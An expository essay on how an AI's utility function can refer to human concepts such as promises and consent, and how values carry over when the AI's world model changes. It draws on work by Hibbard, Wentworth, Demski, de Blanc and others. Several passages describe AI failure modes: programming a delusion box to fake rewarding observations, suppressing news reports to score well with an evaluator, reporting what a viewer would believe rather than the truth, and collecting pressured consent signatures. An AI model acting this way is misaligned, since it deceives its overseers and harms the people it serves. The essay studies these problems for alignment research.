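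The daughter could also release the woman from her promise. This wouldn't make the machine any better at building shelves, so we would expect the woman to still do the job herself if she distrusts its work, but to hand the job over if she was only doing it to keep her promise. The daughter should toss a coin to decide whether to release her, because otherwise she might do so mainly when the shelf is only for soft toys and its quality matters less.

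## Matching human concepts to variables in the machine's world model

All of these tests assume that a promise is the same thing in the machine's world model as in the world models of the people it studies. But "the state" could mean the state in either model. People's utility functions take variables from their own world models, such as friends, forests or, for the woman, her daughter's trust. The machine plans with variables that predict its inputs well, which may be the positions of planks or thousands of unnamed numbers in a neural network. It therefore needs a way to match people's variables to its own.

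### Utility on observations and the delusion box

A designer can avoid having to match human concepts to the machine's variables by defining utility on the machine's own observations and actions, which every machine has. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed how this can fail by imagining an agent with a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's sensors that alters its observations according to a program the agent writes. An agent that seeks high rewards, and receives them as an input, will program the box to show them. An agent with a goal will do much the same if it recognises success by its inputs. So will an agent that tries to predict its inputs, since constant inputs are easy to predict. Of the four kinds of agent they considered, only the one that seeks new knowledge has a reason to leave the box alone, because it learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself.

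Suppose the woman has promised to build the shelf, and the machine's utility is 10 if its camera shows her building it and 0 otherwise. There is a 90% chance that she will build it tonight, so leaving the camera alone has an expected utility of 9. Programming a delusion box to play a film of her building a shelf has a utility of 10, whatever happens in the room.

Hibbard's remedy, in *Model-based Utility Functions*, is to compute utility in two steps. First the machine infers a model $q$ of its environment from its interaction history $h$. Then it averages over the possible courses $z$ of the model's internal states, as in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*:

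$$U(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

The history includes the machine's own decision to program the box. A good model predicts that the camera will then show the film whether or not the woman is working, so seeing the film is not evidence that she is working. The probability that she builds the shelf stays at 90% and the expected utility at 9, so the machine gains nothing by using the box.

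Formally, $U$ is still a function of the interaction history, and the model only changes how the machine calculates the value of each history. This limits the protection, since the machine can recognize a box's inputs as false only if its model includes the box. If someone else had secretly wired the camera to the film, the machine would treat the film as real.

The second step needs $u_q$, a function on the internal states of a model that doesn't exist until the machine has learned it. Hibbard proposed that designers write specifications in advance, which the machine matches to structures in the model it learns. He acknowledged that these specifications are assumptions about the environment, so the method can't work in every possible environment. He still expected it to work for machines that people build to act in the physical world. A specification for "plank" might be manageable, but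 one for "promise" would have to cover sounds, gestures and text messages that have little in common physically.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, describes this gap in general terms. He models a person as choosing the action $a$ that maximises

$$E[u(X) \mid do(a)]$$

where $X$ stands for the variables in her own causal model of the world, and $do(a)$ means that she brings $a$ about.

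Most of the variables a person cares about are latent. Her eyes and ears register light and vibration, but she cares about people and trees, which she has to infer. More sensory data won't always be enough to identify them, because her values can depend on hidden differences between things that look alike, such as whether a smile is genuine. She also doesn't care about atoms as such, since people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields.

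She also cares about the true values of these variables, not her estimates of them. Someone who will never find out may still hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily. She maximises an expected value only because she doesn't know $u(X)$, so a trick that raises only her estimate gives her nothing she wanted.

But a variable in her model may correspond to nothing in the world. Suppose she wants ghosts to be happy, rather than just wanting to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what a machine designed to help her should do.

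This leaves the machine with two bad options. If it plans with her world model, it inherits her mistakes. If it plans with a better one, her utility function may have no inputs. Wentworth's question is which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to her latent variables, if any do, and what "correspond" means here. (The essay is still a point of reference. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, links to it.)

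His opening case involves an AI that shows a person pictures from possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In some of these worlds, a mass killing is taking place in a distant country, but the pictures show it only if the news has reported it. With invented numbers, her answers might be these:

| World | What she sees | Score she gives | Her real utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No killing | Nothing alarming | 0 | 0 |
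| Killing, reported | Mass graves on the news | −100 | −100 |
| Killing, unreported | Nothing alarming | 0 | −100 |

Suppose preventing the killing loses 5 points elsewhere and suppressing the reports loses 1. A machine that has learned from her scores will suppress the reports, an option it rates at −1. Her real utility is then −101, compared with −5 if the machine had prevented the killing.

Wentworth considers asking her to rank the machine's actions instead of pictures. This would work if she could predict everything the actions lead to, had an accurate world model, and had a place in that model for each action. His example is genetic engineering, which might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's world model at all.

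Watching her behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. A machine can't learn from her choices how much she values the happiness of people she will never affect. Nor can it always tell whether she cares about a latent variable or only its visible signs. Suppose her daughter's trust is worth 20 to her, and she thinks that a smile means a 90% chance of trust and no smile a 30% chance. A smile is then worth 18 to her and no smile 6. Someone who cared only about smiles, and valued a smile at 18 and no smile at 6, would make the same choices, as long as neither of them could do anything that made smiles a less reliable sign of trust. A machine that can make the daughter smile without gaining her trust has to know whether the woman it is helping values the trust or only the smiles.

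Defining utility on trajectories or whole futures doesn't help either. As with the promise, the description may leave out what she cares about, or contain it only in a form that the function still has to recognise. And if ghosts don't exist, no future contains them, so enlarging the domain can't supply them as an input.

### Demski's variations

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski (2021) distinguishes Wentworth's problem from several others that people tend to confuse with it. One is that humans can't evaluate whole worlds, so someone has to say what a better evaluation would be. Another is that nobody can write human values down in full, so a machine has to learn them from a small amount of information that points to them. A third is that behaviour leaves values underdetermined, and a fourth is that a machine still uncertain about people's values may have an incentive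 to change them. The ontology mismatch, as Demski calls it, would remain even if a machine knew a person's values and beliefs precisely, because those values and beliefs would still be in the person's own terms.

His main example is depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes many symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose people could only think of it as a single condition and wanted to get rid of it, while a machine modelled the symptoms and their links in detail and had no variable for depression. The machine shouldn't just convince people that depression has gone, and it shouldn't go back to their cruder model, which would make its treatments worse.

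Wentworth suggests translating between the two models as faithfully as possible. Demski thinks this is close but not quite right, because there may be no good translation, and the machine should then fail gracefully instead of using the least bad one. He starts from the perspective of the person who wants help. She can believe that the machine's estimate of depression is more accurate than her own, as she might believe of an outstanding psychiatrist's. He therefore proposes that the machine maximise her values using models that, by her own standards, track what she cares about well.

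That target differs from agreement with her. Suppose she thinks she is right 70% of the time about whether a friend is depressed. A machine that always agrees with her is also right 70% of the time. A machine that is right 95% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to hers, agrees with her only 68% of the time ($0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.05$). Designers who reward agreement with her will therefore get the less accurate machine.

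Demski also changes the ghost example, noting that the original seems to pose no difficulty because nobody has to worry about the happiness of ghosts that don't exist. In his version, someone's whole morality, including her reasons for being honest and hard-working, rests on pleasing the ghosts of her ancestors. If she learned that there were no ghosts, she might keep her values and drop the explanation, drop everything she had justified by ghosts, or sort through her values one by one. A machine could perhaps predict which she would do, but she doesn't now trust her future reaction to be right and would want help thinking it through.

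### Objections to the problem

One commenter on Demski's essay doubts that such cases matter much. Few of a person's values depend on ghosts, so if she learns that there are none, she will still protect her family because of her other values. That seems right for most ordinary beliefs, but it is less reassuring if the machine's model lacks counterparts for most of what people value, as the depression example suggests it might.

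Another commenter objects to the idea of approximating a person's true values, because there may be no precise target to approximate if those values exist only within models of the person. Wentworth's problem still arises without a precise target, since even a vague wish that people keep their promises has a promise as its input.

A review published with *The Pointers Problem* considers the question important but not very new, and finds something missing: people learn, so they don't have one fixed world model. The reviewer proposes a coarse "ontological model" on which the reward is defined, together with a set of more detailed hypotheses about the world. Each hypothesis comes with a map $\iota$ from its own states to states of the coarse model, and the reward of a detailed state $s$ is $r(\iota(s))$. In the shelf example, the coarse model might distinguish only "promise open" from "no promise".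 One hypothesis could describe speech as sound waves and another as brain activity, and $\iota$ would say which of their states count as an open promise. The utility function then applies under every hypothesis, though someone has to supply the maps. (What to do when a new model has no such map is a separate matter.)

A machine trained on enormous amounts of text may well have learned what people mean by a promise. But for its utility function to take that concept as an input, a designer has to find the concept among the machine's variables or create a training signal that depends on it alone.

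The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, gave an early description of this mismatch in its December 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The report describes a machine that guards a diamond. The machine may detect that a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and people want it to report this. They can train it on questions whose answers they know. It may then learn to translate the information in its world model into human concepts, or it may learn to report what a person watching the camera would believe. Both strategies give the right answer in every case that the trainers can judge correctly, so the training can't distinguish between them.

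### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If people judge what they believe they saw, a machine can try to model those beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts with the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave it credit when the hand was only in front of the ball. A machine that modeled their beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping rather than hovering.

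In their theory, a person evaluates a trajectory $\xi$ by a set of features, which are high-level properties such as "the ball is in the hand". Let $\lambda_i(\xi)$ be the degree to which feature $i$ is really present and $R_i$ its value to her. The utility of the trajectory, which they call its return, is

$$G(\xi) = \sum_i \lambda_i(\xi)\,R_i$$

The features can describe the trajectory as a whole, so the return needn't split into rewards for single steps. Ordinary rewards are the special case in which each feature counts how often one kind of step occurs. When she sees an observation $o$, such as a video, she believes that feature $i$ is present to the degree $\epsilon_i(o)$, and gives the score

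$$G_O(o) = \sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\,R_i$$

For the shelf example, we can use four features:

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Built by hand | 6 |
| Built by machine | 8 |
| Promise kept | 4 |
| Promise broken | −8 |

A kept promise then gives $6 + 4 = 10$ and a broken one $8 - 8 = 0$, as in her table. (With "she promised" in place of the last two features, no values would fit, since the promise would have to be worth both 4 and −8.)

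Suppose the woman scores recordings of simulated evenings, one for each case. In the recording where the machine builds the shelf after a promise, a bad camera angle makes it look as though the person did the work, so she gives it 10. A machine that assumes she saw what happened concludes that $8 + R_{\text{broken}} = 10$, so breaking a promise is worth 2. A machine that models her belief treats the recording as a second example of a kept promise. It learns the other three values correctly and leaves the fourth undetermined. If she then notices the broken promise in one further recording and scores that recording 0, the machine can infer that the fourth value is −8.

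Lang and Forré prove general conditions under which this works. If the machine has a correct model of which features each trajectory contains and what the person believes about each observation, it can recover her return function from her scores, except for changes to the feature values that would leave every score the same but alter the return of some possible trajectory. No such changes exist if the features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the features she believes she saw in various observations. Her beliefs can therefore be wrong in some cases, as long as the machine has a correct model of her errors and other cases supply the missing information.

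Lang and Forré relax the unrealistic assumption that a person's features and beliefs are known exactly. The machine may use a different belief model if that model can reproduce every combination of returns and scores that the true one can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. The first condition holds if a single linear map translates the machine's features into the person's, both for what is actually in a trajectory and for what she believes about an observation. They suggest taking the machine's features from the internal activations of a large pretrained model, because earlier research often found human concepts there as linear combinations. So that the model misses what the person misses, they would instruct or fine-tune it to think like a human evaluator.

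They call this last part speculative. A language model can imitate a person's answers, but it is unclear whether its internal activations also imitate her beliefs. The amount of feedback required is another obstacle. If the activations for different trajectories vary in 10,000 independent directions, she has to score at least 10,000 recordings, unless the designers can rule out some feature values in advance.

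Lang and Forré's theory also permits a single feature called "goodness", whose amount in each trajectory equals how much she values that trajectory. They point out that this model is useless, because anyone who knew how much goodness each trajectory contains would already know the return function. The method therefore helps only if recognising kept and broken promises is easier than saying how good an evening was.

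The machine's beliefs about hidden states can be wrong too. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that infers hidden states with an imperfect world model and then learns rewards from comparisons. Their bound on the reward error has one part that shrinks as people make more comparisons, and another that comes from errors in the world model and remains however many comparisons people make.

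They assume that the environment forgets its past quickly enough to keep errors about hidden states from building up. Any two current hidden states must give substantially overlapping probabilities for the next state. A promise that is certain to stay open from breakfast until evening violates this, because "promised" and "not promised" then never lead to the same next state. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary, so a machine might still track the promise accurately, but their guarantee doesn't cover that case.

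### Natural latents

Lang and Forré need a translation between two sets of features, but they don't explain why one should exist. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give conditions that guarantee one. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observable variables but may explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

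In the shelf example, Alice is the woman and Bob is the machine. Let $X_1$ be her diary entry for the day and $X_2$ her daughter's messages to a friend, and let $\Lambda$ be a latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell use two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know $\Lambda$, neither observable tells you anything more about the other. In symbols, $P(X_1,X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
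- Redundancy: each observable alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$. In symbols, $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

The unknown bias of a die satisfies mediation over many rolls, since the rolls are independent once you know the bias, but a single roll doesn't reveal it. The colour of a bicycle satisfies redundancy over small patches of a photograph of it, because you can read the colour off any patch. A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is one, if the observables are the detailed states of well-separated regions. Every region has the same temperature, and nothing else about one region helps to predict another.

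The theorem applies when Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and both of their latent variables satisfy mediation. Alice's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

Suppose the diary and the messages both clearly record whether the woman made a promise that day. The diary also mentions her back and the messages mention homework, but these details are unrelated. "She promised" is then a natural latent. The machine's variable might have twelve values, each standing for some pattern of sound. By mediation, the diary and the messages are independent given any one of these values. Yet what they record about a promise always matches. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so each of the twelve values must either always occur with a promise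 or never do. The translation is a list that sorts the values into those two groups.

Conversely, redundancy is necessary. The machine could use the whole diary entry $X_1$ as its latent variable, because the messages add no information about $X_1$ once it is known. The woman's concept is then a function of the machine's only if the diary entry alone determines her concept. The same argument applies to the messages.

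If both variables are natural latents over the same observables, each determines the other, so they are the same concept under different names. Both directions still hold approximately when there are small errors. Wentworth and Lorell then require only that each observable leaves little uncertainty about $\Lambda$, and conclude that Bob's variable leaves little uncertainty about Alice's.

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but someone still has to find it. Its assumptions can also fail. A model built for carpentry needn't explain why diaries match messages, so it may have no variable for the promise. The theorem also doesn't apply to a promise that leaves no trace in anything both the woman and the machine observe.

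### Do process values rest on natural latents?

The promise in this example is an easy case, because two people heard it and both wrote about it. Who built the shelf should be easy too, since the work leaves sawdust, sore hands and a memory, any of which can reveal who did it. Consent is harder, because it depends on what the person understood and whether she was free to refuse.

Suppose the woman really consents to the drilling in half of all cases. Her signature on a form and her mood the next day each match her consent 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. Consent then satisfies mediation exactly but falls short of redundancy, because either sign alone leaves about 0.29 of the original one bit of uncertainty about whether she consented. The machine could use "she signed the form" as its latent variable and still predict the observables well, although the signature is misleading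 in 5% of cases. If that machine is rewarded for obtaining consent, it will look for ways to obtain signatures, and the share of misleading ones will probably grow.

More evidence can bring consent close to being a natural latent. Suppose each of the two observables is a set of nine signs, such as her words, tone and questions, and each sign is right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority of a set is wrong in only about 0.09% of cases. Under pressure, the errors are no longer independent. Someone who is afraid to refuse may sign, nod, smile and say yes again in the morning. These signs all follow from "she appears to agree", so that becomes the natural latent over them, and it differs from consent in the cases that matter most, when she agrees out of fear.

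Adding what she tells a friend in private could reveal the pressure. But if the public signs are one observable and the private conversation is the other, the public signs alone still don't determine whether she consented. Each observable would have to include some evidence that fear hadn't distorted. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents can agree on how to divide the evidence, and the result for consent depends heavily on that division.

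Fair chances are similar. You can't tell from one flip of the mother's coin whether it has two heads, but you almost certainly could from a thousand. Whether the coin is fair is therefore close to a natural latent over two batches of a thousand flips, but not over two single flips. A family with one treat to give away sees only one flip.

### How far machine concepts match human ones

The theorem gives conditions that guarantee a match, but concepts may match in practice even when those conditions aren't met. Wentworth and Lorell think concepts substantially agree by default. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things a word could refer to. Researchers have found many interpretable structures in neural networks, including some that appear to correspond to human concepts. Parts of separately trained networks can also work together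 when joined or merged, which suggests that the networks represent things similarly.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the opposite premise, that humans and machines have different concepts at many levels. They expect the concepts to differ even when they share a label. For example, researchers named one unit in a network the "sentiment neuron" because it tracked the mood of a text fairly well. Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new word for what it detects, as a reminder that it probably isn't quite what people mean by sentiment. They argue that people need new words for machine concepts, and machines need new words for human ones, because a concept that takes a paragraph to describe each time is hard to use or combine with others.

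Their clearest evidence comes from games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised top players with the 37th move of its second game against Lee Sedol, and according to Hewitt and colleagues, people still don't understand the general idea behind that move. They also cite a 2023 study in which other researchers extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. So people can evidently learn some concepts they didn't have before. But four grandmasters are a small and unusual sample, and we can learn little about promises from chess positions.

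As a proof of concept, Hewitt and colleagues also taught a language model new words. They trained only each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, on examples of preferred responses. One word stood for a human idea of how long a response should be and another for a human idea of variety, and using them in prompts changed the responses as intended. A third stood for the model's own concept of a good response, and they report that it can help people understand that concept.

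They also discuss the view that larger models trained on more data will end up sharing our concepts. They accept that the gap between human and machine concepts may have seemed to narrow while machines were approaching human performance, but they expect it to widen as machines surpass people. They add that some inputs still fool models in ways people can't make sense of, as when a meaningless change to a prompt drastically alters the response. The widening gap is a prediction rather than a measured result, and machines could develop many new concepts without losing the ones they share with us. For example, a machine that understands fusion better than any physicist might still mean the same as we do by "she promised".

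None of this evidence tests whether a model's concept of a promise or of consent picks out the same cases as a person's. In principle, designers could teach a machine a new word for the woman's idea of consent, the way Hewitt and colleagues taught their words for length and variety. But if every example of consent came with a signature and every refusal without one, the word could just as well mean "signed". To rule that out, the designers would need examples in which someone signed under pressure, and they would have to recognise the pressure themselves.

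## Translating the utility function when the world model changes

Suppose the machine has learned which variable in its world model stands for the woman's promise. If it switches to a better model, its utility function may refer to things that the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In classical physics, the movement of atoms determines the temperature. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not refer to them at all.

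Wei Dai's essay *Ontological Crisis in Humans* describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. A prankster replaces the robot's model of everyday objects with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function can't process the new inputs. A crash is easier to notice than a translation of the utility function that runs but gives the wrong utilities.

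*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a reference site founded by Yudkowsky, separates two difficulties with a hand-written goal of making diamonds. The programmers may be unable to find diamonds in the agent's model, a problem that natural latents might help with. They may also not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since carbon nuclei contain protons, protons contain quarks, and quarks may contain something else. Physicists may therefore change the model even after the programmers have matched the concept to it well.

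### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc works with finite-state models. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to one of $n$ hidden states, and the agent receives a sensor symbol. The previous state and the action $x$ determine the probabilities of the next state, which form a matrix $T^x$. The current state determines the probabilities of the sensor symbols, which form a matrix $A$. In both matrices, each column corresponds to one state.

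The agent has a utility function $U$ on the states of its old model $O_0$, but now considers a new model $O_1$ more accurate. Both models use the same actions and sensor symbols. De Blanc constructs a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones and then applies the old utility function, which gives $U \circ \phi$. The map is stochastic, so a new state $s'$ can correspond to several old states $s$ with different probabilities, and its utility is their average:

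$$U'(s') = \sum_s \phi(s \mid s')\,U(s)$$

The agent predicts with the new model and needs the old one only to evaluate the results. De Blanc wants $\phi$ to meet three requirements:

- It depends only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone has labelled their states.
- If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical except for the labels, it matches each state with its counterpart.
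- If the models are nearly isomorphic, it comes close to such a matching.

He defends the last requirement by pointing out that both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble it and therefore each other.

To measure how close a map comes, he adds a second map $\phi^{-1}$ from old states to new ones, which doesn't have to be a true inverse. Each model should then be able to simulate the other. To predict an action in the new model, we can translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. So $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$ should be close to $T_1^x$, and the same should hold in the other direction. The models should also predict similar sensor symbols. De Blanc chooses the two maps that minimise

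$$\begin{aligned}&\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi)\\ {}+{}&\sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\,T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})\end{aligned}$$

(The printed formula has an extra factor in each sensor term, which makes the sizes of the matrices incompatible. The paper's text describes the version above.)

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns. For two distributions $p$ and $q$, the divergence is $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$. It is 0 if they are equal, grows as $q$ becomes a worse prediction of outcomes drawn from $p$, and is infinite if some outcome has probability 0 under $q$ but not under $p$.

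### Four squares become five

De Blanc tested the method on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It then discovers the corridor has five squares.

He searched for the maps by hill climbing, a method that makes small changes and keeps the ones that improve the score. The search found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this $\phi$:

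| New square | Old square |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The new right end therefore has a utility of 1 and the other squares have 0, so the agent should still go there. De Blanc considers this the intuitive answer, though with some effort he can also imagine an agent that stops one step short because the corridor is longer than it expected.

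He says that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. That holds at the ends, but by his figures the middle square returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276. Predictions from the middle are also poor. In the new model, moving right from square 3 always leads to square 4. Making the same prediction through the old model with his matrices gives square 4 a probability of 0.36 and square 5 a probability of 0.50.

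The goal carries over to the new model because it is at an end, where the map from old squares to new ones is almost certain. If the agent had instead wanted to stand on old square 2, new square 2 would be worth 1 and the middle square about 0.5, and it isn't clear what half a success would mean.

### Limits of the method and objections to it

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to finite-state models and takes too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do if someone replaces the agent's sensors or motors, or if the models are continuous or use time steps of different lengths. He hopes the paper will lead others to work on the problem.

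One reader in the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* thinks it is too early to look for algorithms, because choosing and upgrading an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems. Another asks why de Blanc's paper uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric. The asymmetry does little harm here, because the formula includes both directions, so swapping the two models leaves the total unchanged. But the reader is right that the paper never explains the choice, and a different measure could favour a different map.

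A different critic imagines an agent that wants to reach the far end of a line. The agent used to distinguish ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and its utility was equal to the position's number. Now it distinguishes a hundred. If each block of ten new positions maps to one old position, the new utility function rises in steps, and the agent gains nothing by moving from 50 to 59. Among utility functions with the right averages, the critic would favour smooth, simple or symmetric ones. A stochastic map can also smooth out the steps. Either way, someone has to judge whether smoothness suits the value in question. It probably suits a distance, but it may not suit promise-keeping, because many people think a promise is either kept or broken.

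Ignoring labels causes a further problem for promises. Suppose the woman promises out of earshot on half of all evenings. The machine's old model has two equally likely hidden states, "promise open" and "no promise", which lead to the same sensor symbols whatever the machine does. Its new model includes the fact that she clears the workbench after making a promise, so the machine can now tell the two cases apart. One map pairs them with the old states correctly, and another pairs them the wrong way round. Because the two old states behave identically, de Blanc's formula gives both maps exactly the same score. Under the wrong one, the machine sees a cleared workbench, evaluates the evening as one without a promise and builds the shelf. It expects a utility of 8, and she gets 0. Only the labels could have prevented this. (If the machine had heard the promise, the sound would give the two states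 different connections to the sensors, and the tie would disappear.)

### A walk through the corridor

De Blanc's paper considers utilities of states. The following argument isn't in the paper, but it uses his corridor example to show that a map between states need not preserve the utilities of trajectories.

Suppose a trajectory has a utility of 1 if the agent walks from the left end to the right end without stopping, and 0 otherwise. Stopping means being in the same square at two successive times. In the new corridor, the agent walks through squares 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If we translate each state separately with de Blanc's map, we get one of two old trajectories:

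$$1,2,2,3,4 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1,2,3,3,4$$

Both contain a stop, so both have a utility of 0, and any average of their utilities is also 0. The agent has violated a value about stopping even though it moved at every step.

No other map between states would fix this. In the old corridor, each move without a stop changes the square's number by exactly 1, so the walk's four moves would change it by an even number if none were a stop. But going from square 1 to square 4 changes it by 3. Any map that matches the ends correctly must therefore produce a stop, or a jump that the old corridor doesn't allow.

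The stops in these translations are also impossible in the old model, where an agent that moves right from square 2 always arrives in square 3 and can stay in a square only by walking into an end wall. The designer had no reason to think about stops in the middle of the corridor when she wrote the utility function, but the translated function depends on the utility that the original function assigns to them.

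We could map whole trajectories instead. For example, we could delete any repeated square that comes from the map rather than from the agent's behaviour. The walk then becomes 1, 2, 3, 4, with no stop, but it has three moves instead of four. If the agent were also supposed to arrive within three moves, this translation would hide the delay. No trajectory from one end of the old corridor to the other has exactly four moves and no stop, so the translator has to decide whether stopping or duration matters more.

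In general, suppose the old utility depends on a trajectory $\tau$ only through some property $\rho(\tau)$, such as whether the agent stopped, so that $U(\tau) = u(\rho(\tau))$. A map $\Phi$ from new trajectories to old ones then has to satisfy

$$\rho(\Phi(\tau')) = \rho'(\tau')$$

where $\rho'$ is the corresponding property of the new trajectory $\tau'$. It isn't enough to preserve the states and their order. For consent, the map would also have to preserve whether the woman agreed before the drilling and whether her answer still applied. Once someone has specified $\rho'$, though, we can calculate the new utility directly as $u(\rho'(\tau'))$ and don't need $\Phi$. Most of the work is in finding the new property.

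Adding memory to the state can help here, as it did with Markov rewards. If both models include a bit for "has stopped" and $\phi$ matches the two bits, a map between states does preserve the value. But the bit, like the promise, doesn't help with prediction, so a newly learned model may drop it.

### Half a shelf

In the shelf example so far, the machine's model has had a variable for who builds the shelf, either the woman or the machine. Suppose its new model instead records who made each decision and each movement, and describes an evening by the woman's share of them. When one of them built the shelf alone, her share was 100% or 0%. Now she has hurt her wrist, and they could build the shelf together, each making half of the decisions and half of the movements.

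De Blanc's method could easily treat this evening like the middle square and map it to "she builds it" and "the machine builds it" with equal probabilities. Its utility after a promise is then

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$$

But she might rate the evening 9, because she spent it on her daughter's shelf and kept her word as well as her wrist allowed, or 0, because "by hand" meant without the machine. A utility of 5 would mean she is indifferent between this evening and a coin flip between a kept promise and a broken one, which few people would say about work they did together.

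The map treats an unclear concept as an uncertain fact. If the machine didn't know who had built the shelf, and thought each of them was equally likely to have done it, 5 would be correct, and further evidence could settle the matter. But the machine already knows who did every part of the work, so no further fact about the evening would show that she had "really" built the shelf.

The difference can affect what the machine does. Suppose they could also wait until her wrist heals and she can build the shelf alone. Because of the delay, this option is worth 6. A machine that assigns 5 to building the shelf together will wait. If she would have assigned 9 to building it together, waiting loses her 3 points.

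Suppose instead that the machine is uncertain about her judgement and thinks 9 and 0 equally likely. Building together is then worth 4.5 on average, less than the earlier 5. But the machine can now ask her. If she says 9, they build the shelf together, and if she says 0, they wait, which is worth 6. Interrupting her lowers utility by 0.5, so asking is worth $0.5 \times 9 + 0.5 \times 6 - 0.5 = 7$. This is more than waiting without asking, so the machine asks. Under de Blanc's map, the machine treats the 5 as final and has no reason to ask.

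De Blanc lists a similar idea among his open problems. One could specify a single model, assign utilities to only some of its states and have the agent generalise to the rest, instead of separating uncertainty about the model from uncertainty about the state. The half-built shelf would then start without a utility, and how the agent should generalise remains open.

### Why utility over interaction histories survives

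A utility function on interaction histories needs no translation when the agent's model changes, because the agent's possible actions and sensor symbols stay the same. De Blanc mentions AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which maximises the values arriving through a reward channel. AIXI's goal stays the same if it moves from a classical explanation of its inputs to a quantum one.

A utility function over observation histories still works when the world model changes because it doesn't depend on the model. For the same reason, it can't take account of what the machine learns about the world. Suppose a history is worth 10 if the microphone picks up the words "I promise" and the camera later shows the woman building the shelf. If the machine learns that the words came from the television, it will predict her behaviour better, but the history will still be worth 10. De Blanc objects that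 a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that designers care about, and the delusion box shows how an agent could exploit that.

Hibbard's two-step method avoids some of this by evaluating the model's internal states. But it needs a new function $u_q$ for every new model $q$, so it still requires translation. Replacing a camera or microphone can also change the sensor symbols, in which case even a function on histories needs a translation.

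*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) adds that agents with different sensors and actions have reward functions on different domains. For example, the woman's history includes a sore wrist but none of the machine's camera images. This difference makes it hard even to define what it means for a machine to have the same goals as a person.

### How people manage

People usually revise their world models without losing their values. According to Dai, they do this by keeping their old concepts and utilities and adding a few rules that use the new physics where it helps. The woman may have learned at school that a plank is mostly empty space, but she needs that kind of knowledge only to choose the right screws, if at all, and she never has to decide which movements of particles constitute a promise.

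An agent could copy this approach by building any models it liked but evaluating outcomes only in its original concepts. It would still need a way to tell which new states fall under those concepts, as $\phi$ does in de Blanc's method. People do this by recognising things, which works well when the world looks familiar. Dai doubts that it will work in a future where people have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds. If a copy of the woman built the shelf, she couldn't tell from her everyday idea of doing something herself whether she had kept her promise.

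The standard example of a human ontological crisis is the loss of religious faith. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) describes a devout Christian who helps the poor because of the Bible. When she stops believing, she may keep the goal and justify it by common decency instead. Dai doesn't consider this a severe crisis, because removing gods from a world model of gods, people and matter changes it little compared with replacing everything in it with particles. A commenter replies that the change would be enormous for someone who put pleasing God above everything else, because considerations that had barely affected her choices would then decide all of them. Dai doubts that anyone has such preferences, since religious people often break what they take to be God's commands.

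Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) points out that most of the usual examples have fairly obvious answers. The same is true of de Blanc's corridor. Success in such cases is therefore weak evidence that people, or methods modelled on them, can handle hard ones. Dai thinks there may be no principled translation, because evolution put our everyday world models together from whatever worked. In that case, he suggests, nihilism might be a reasonable response.

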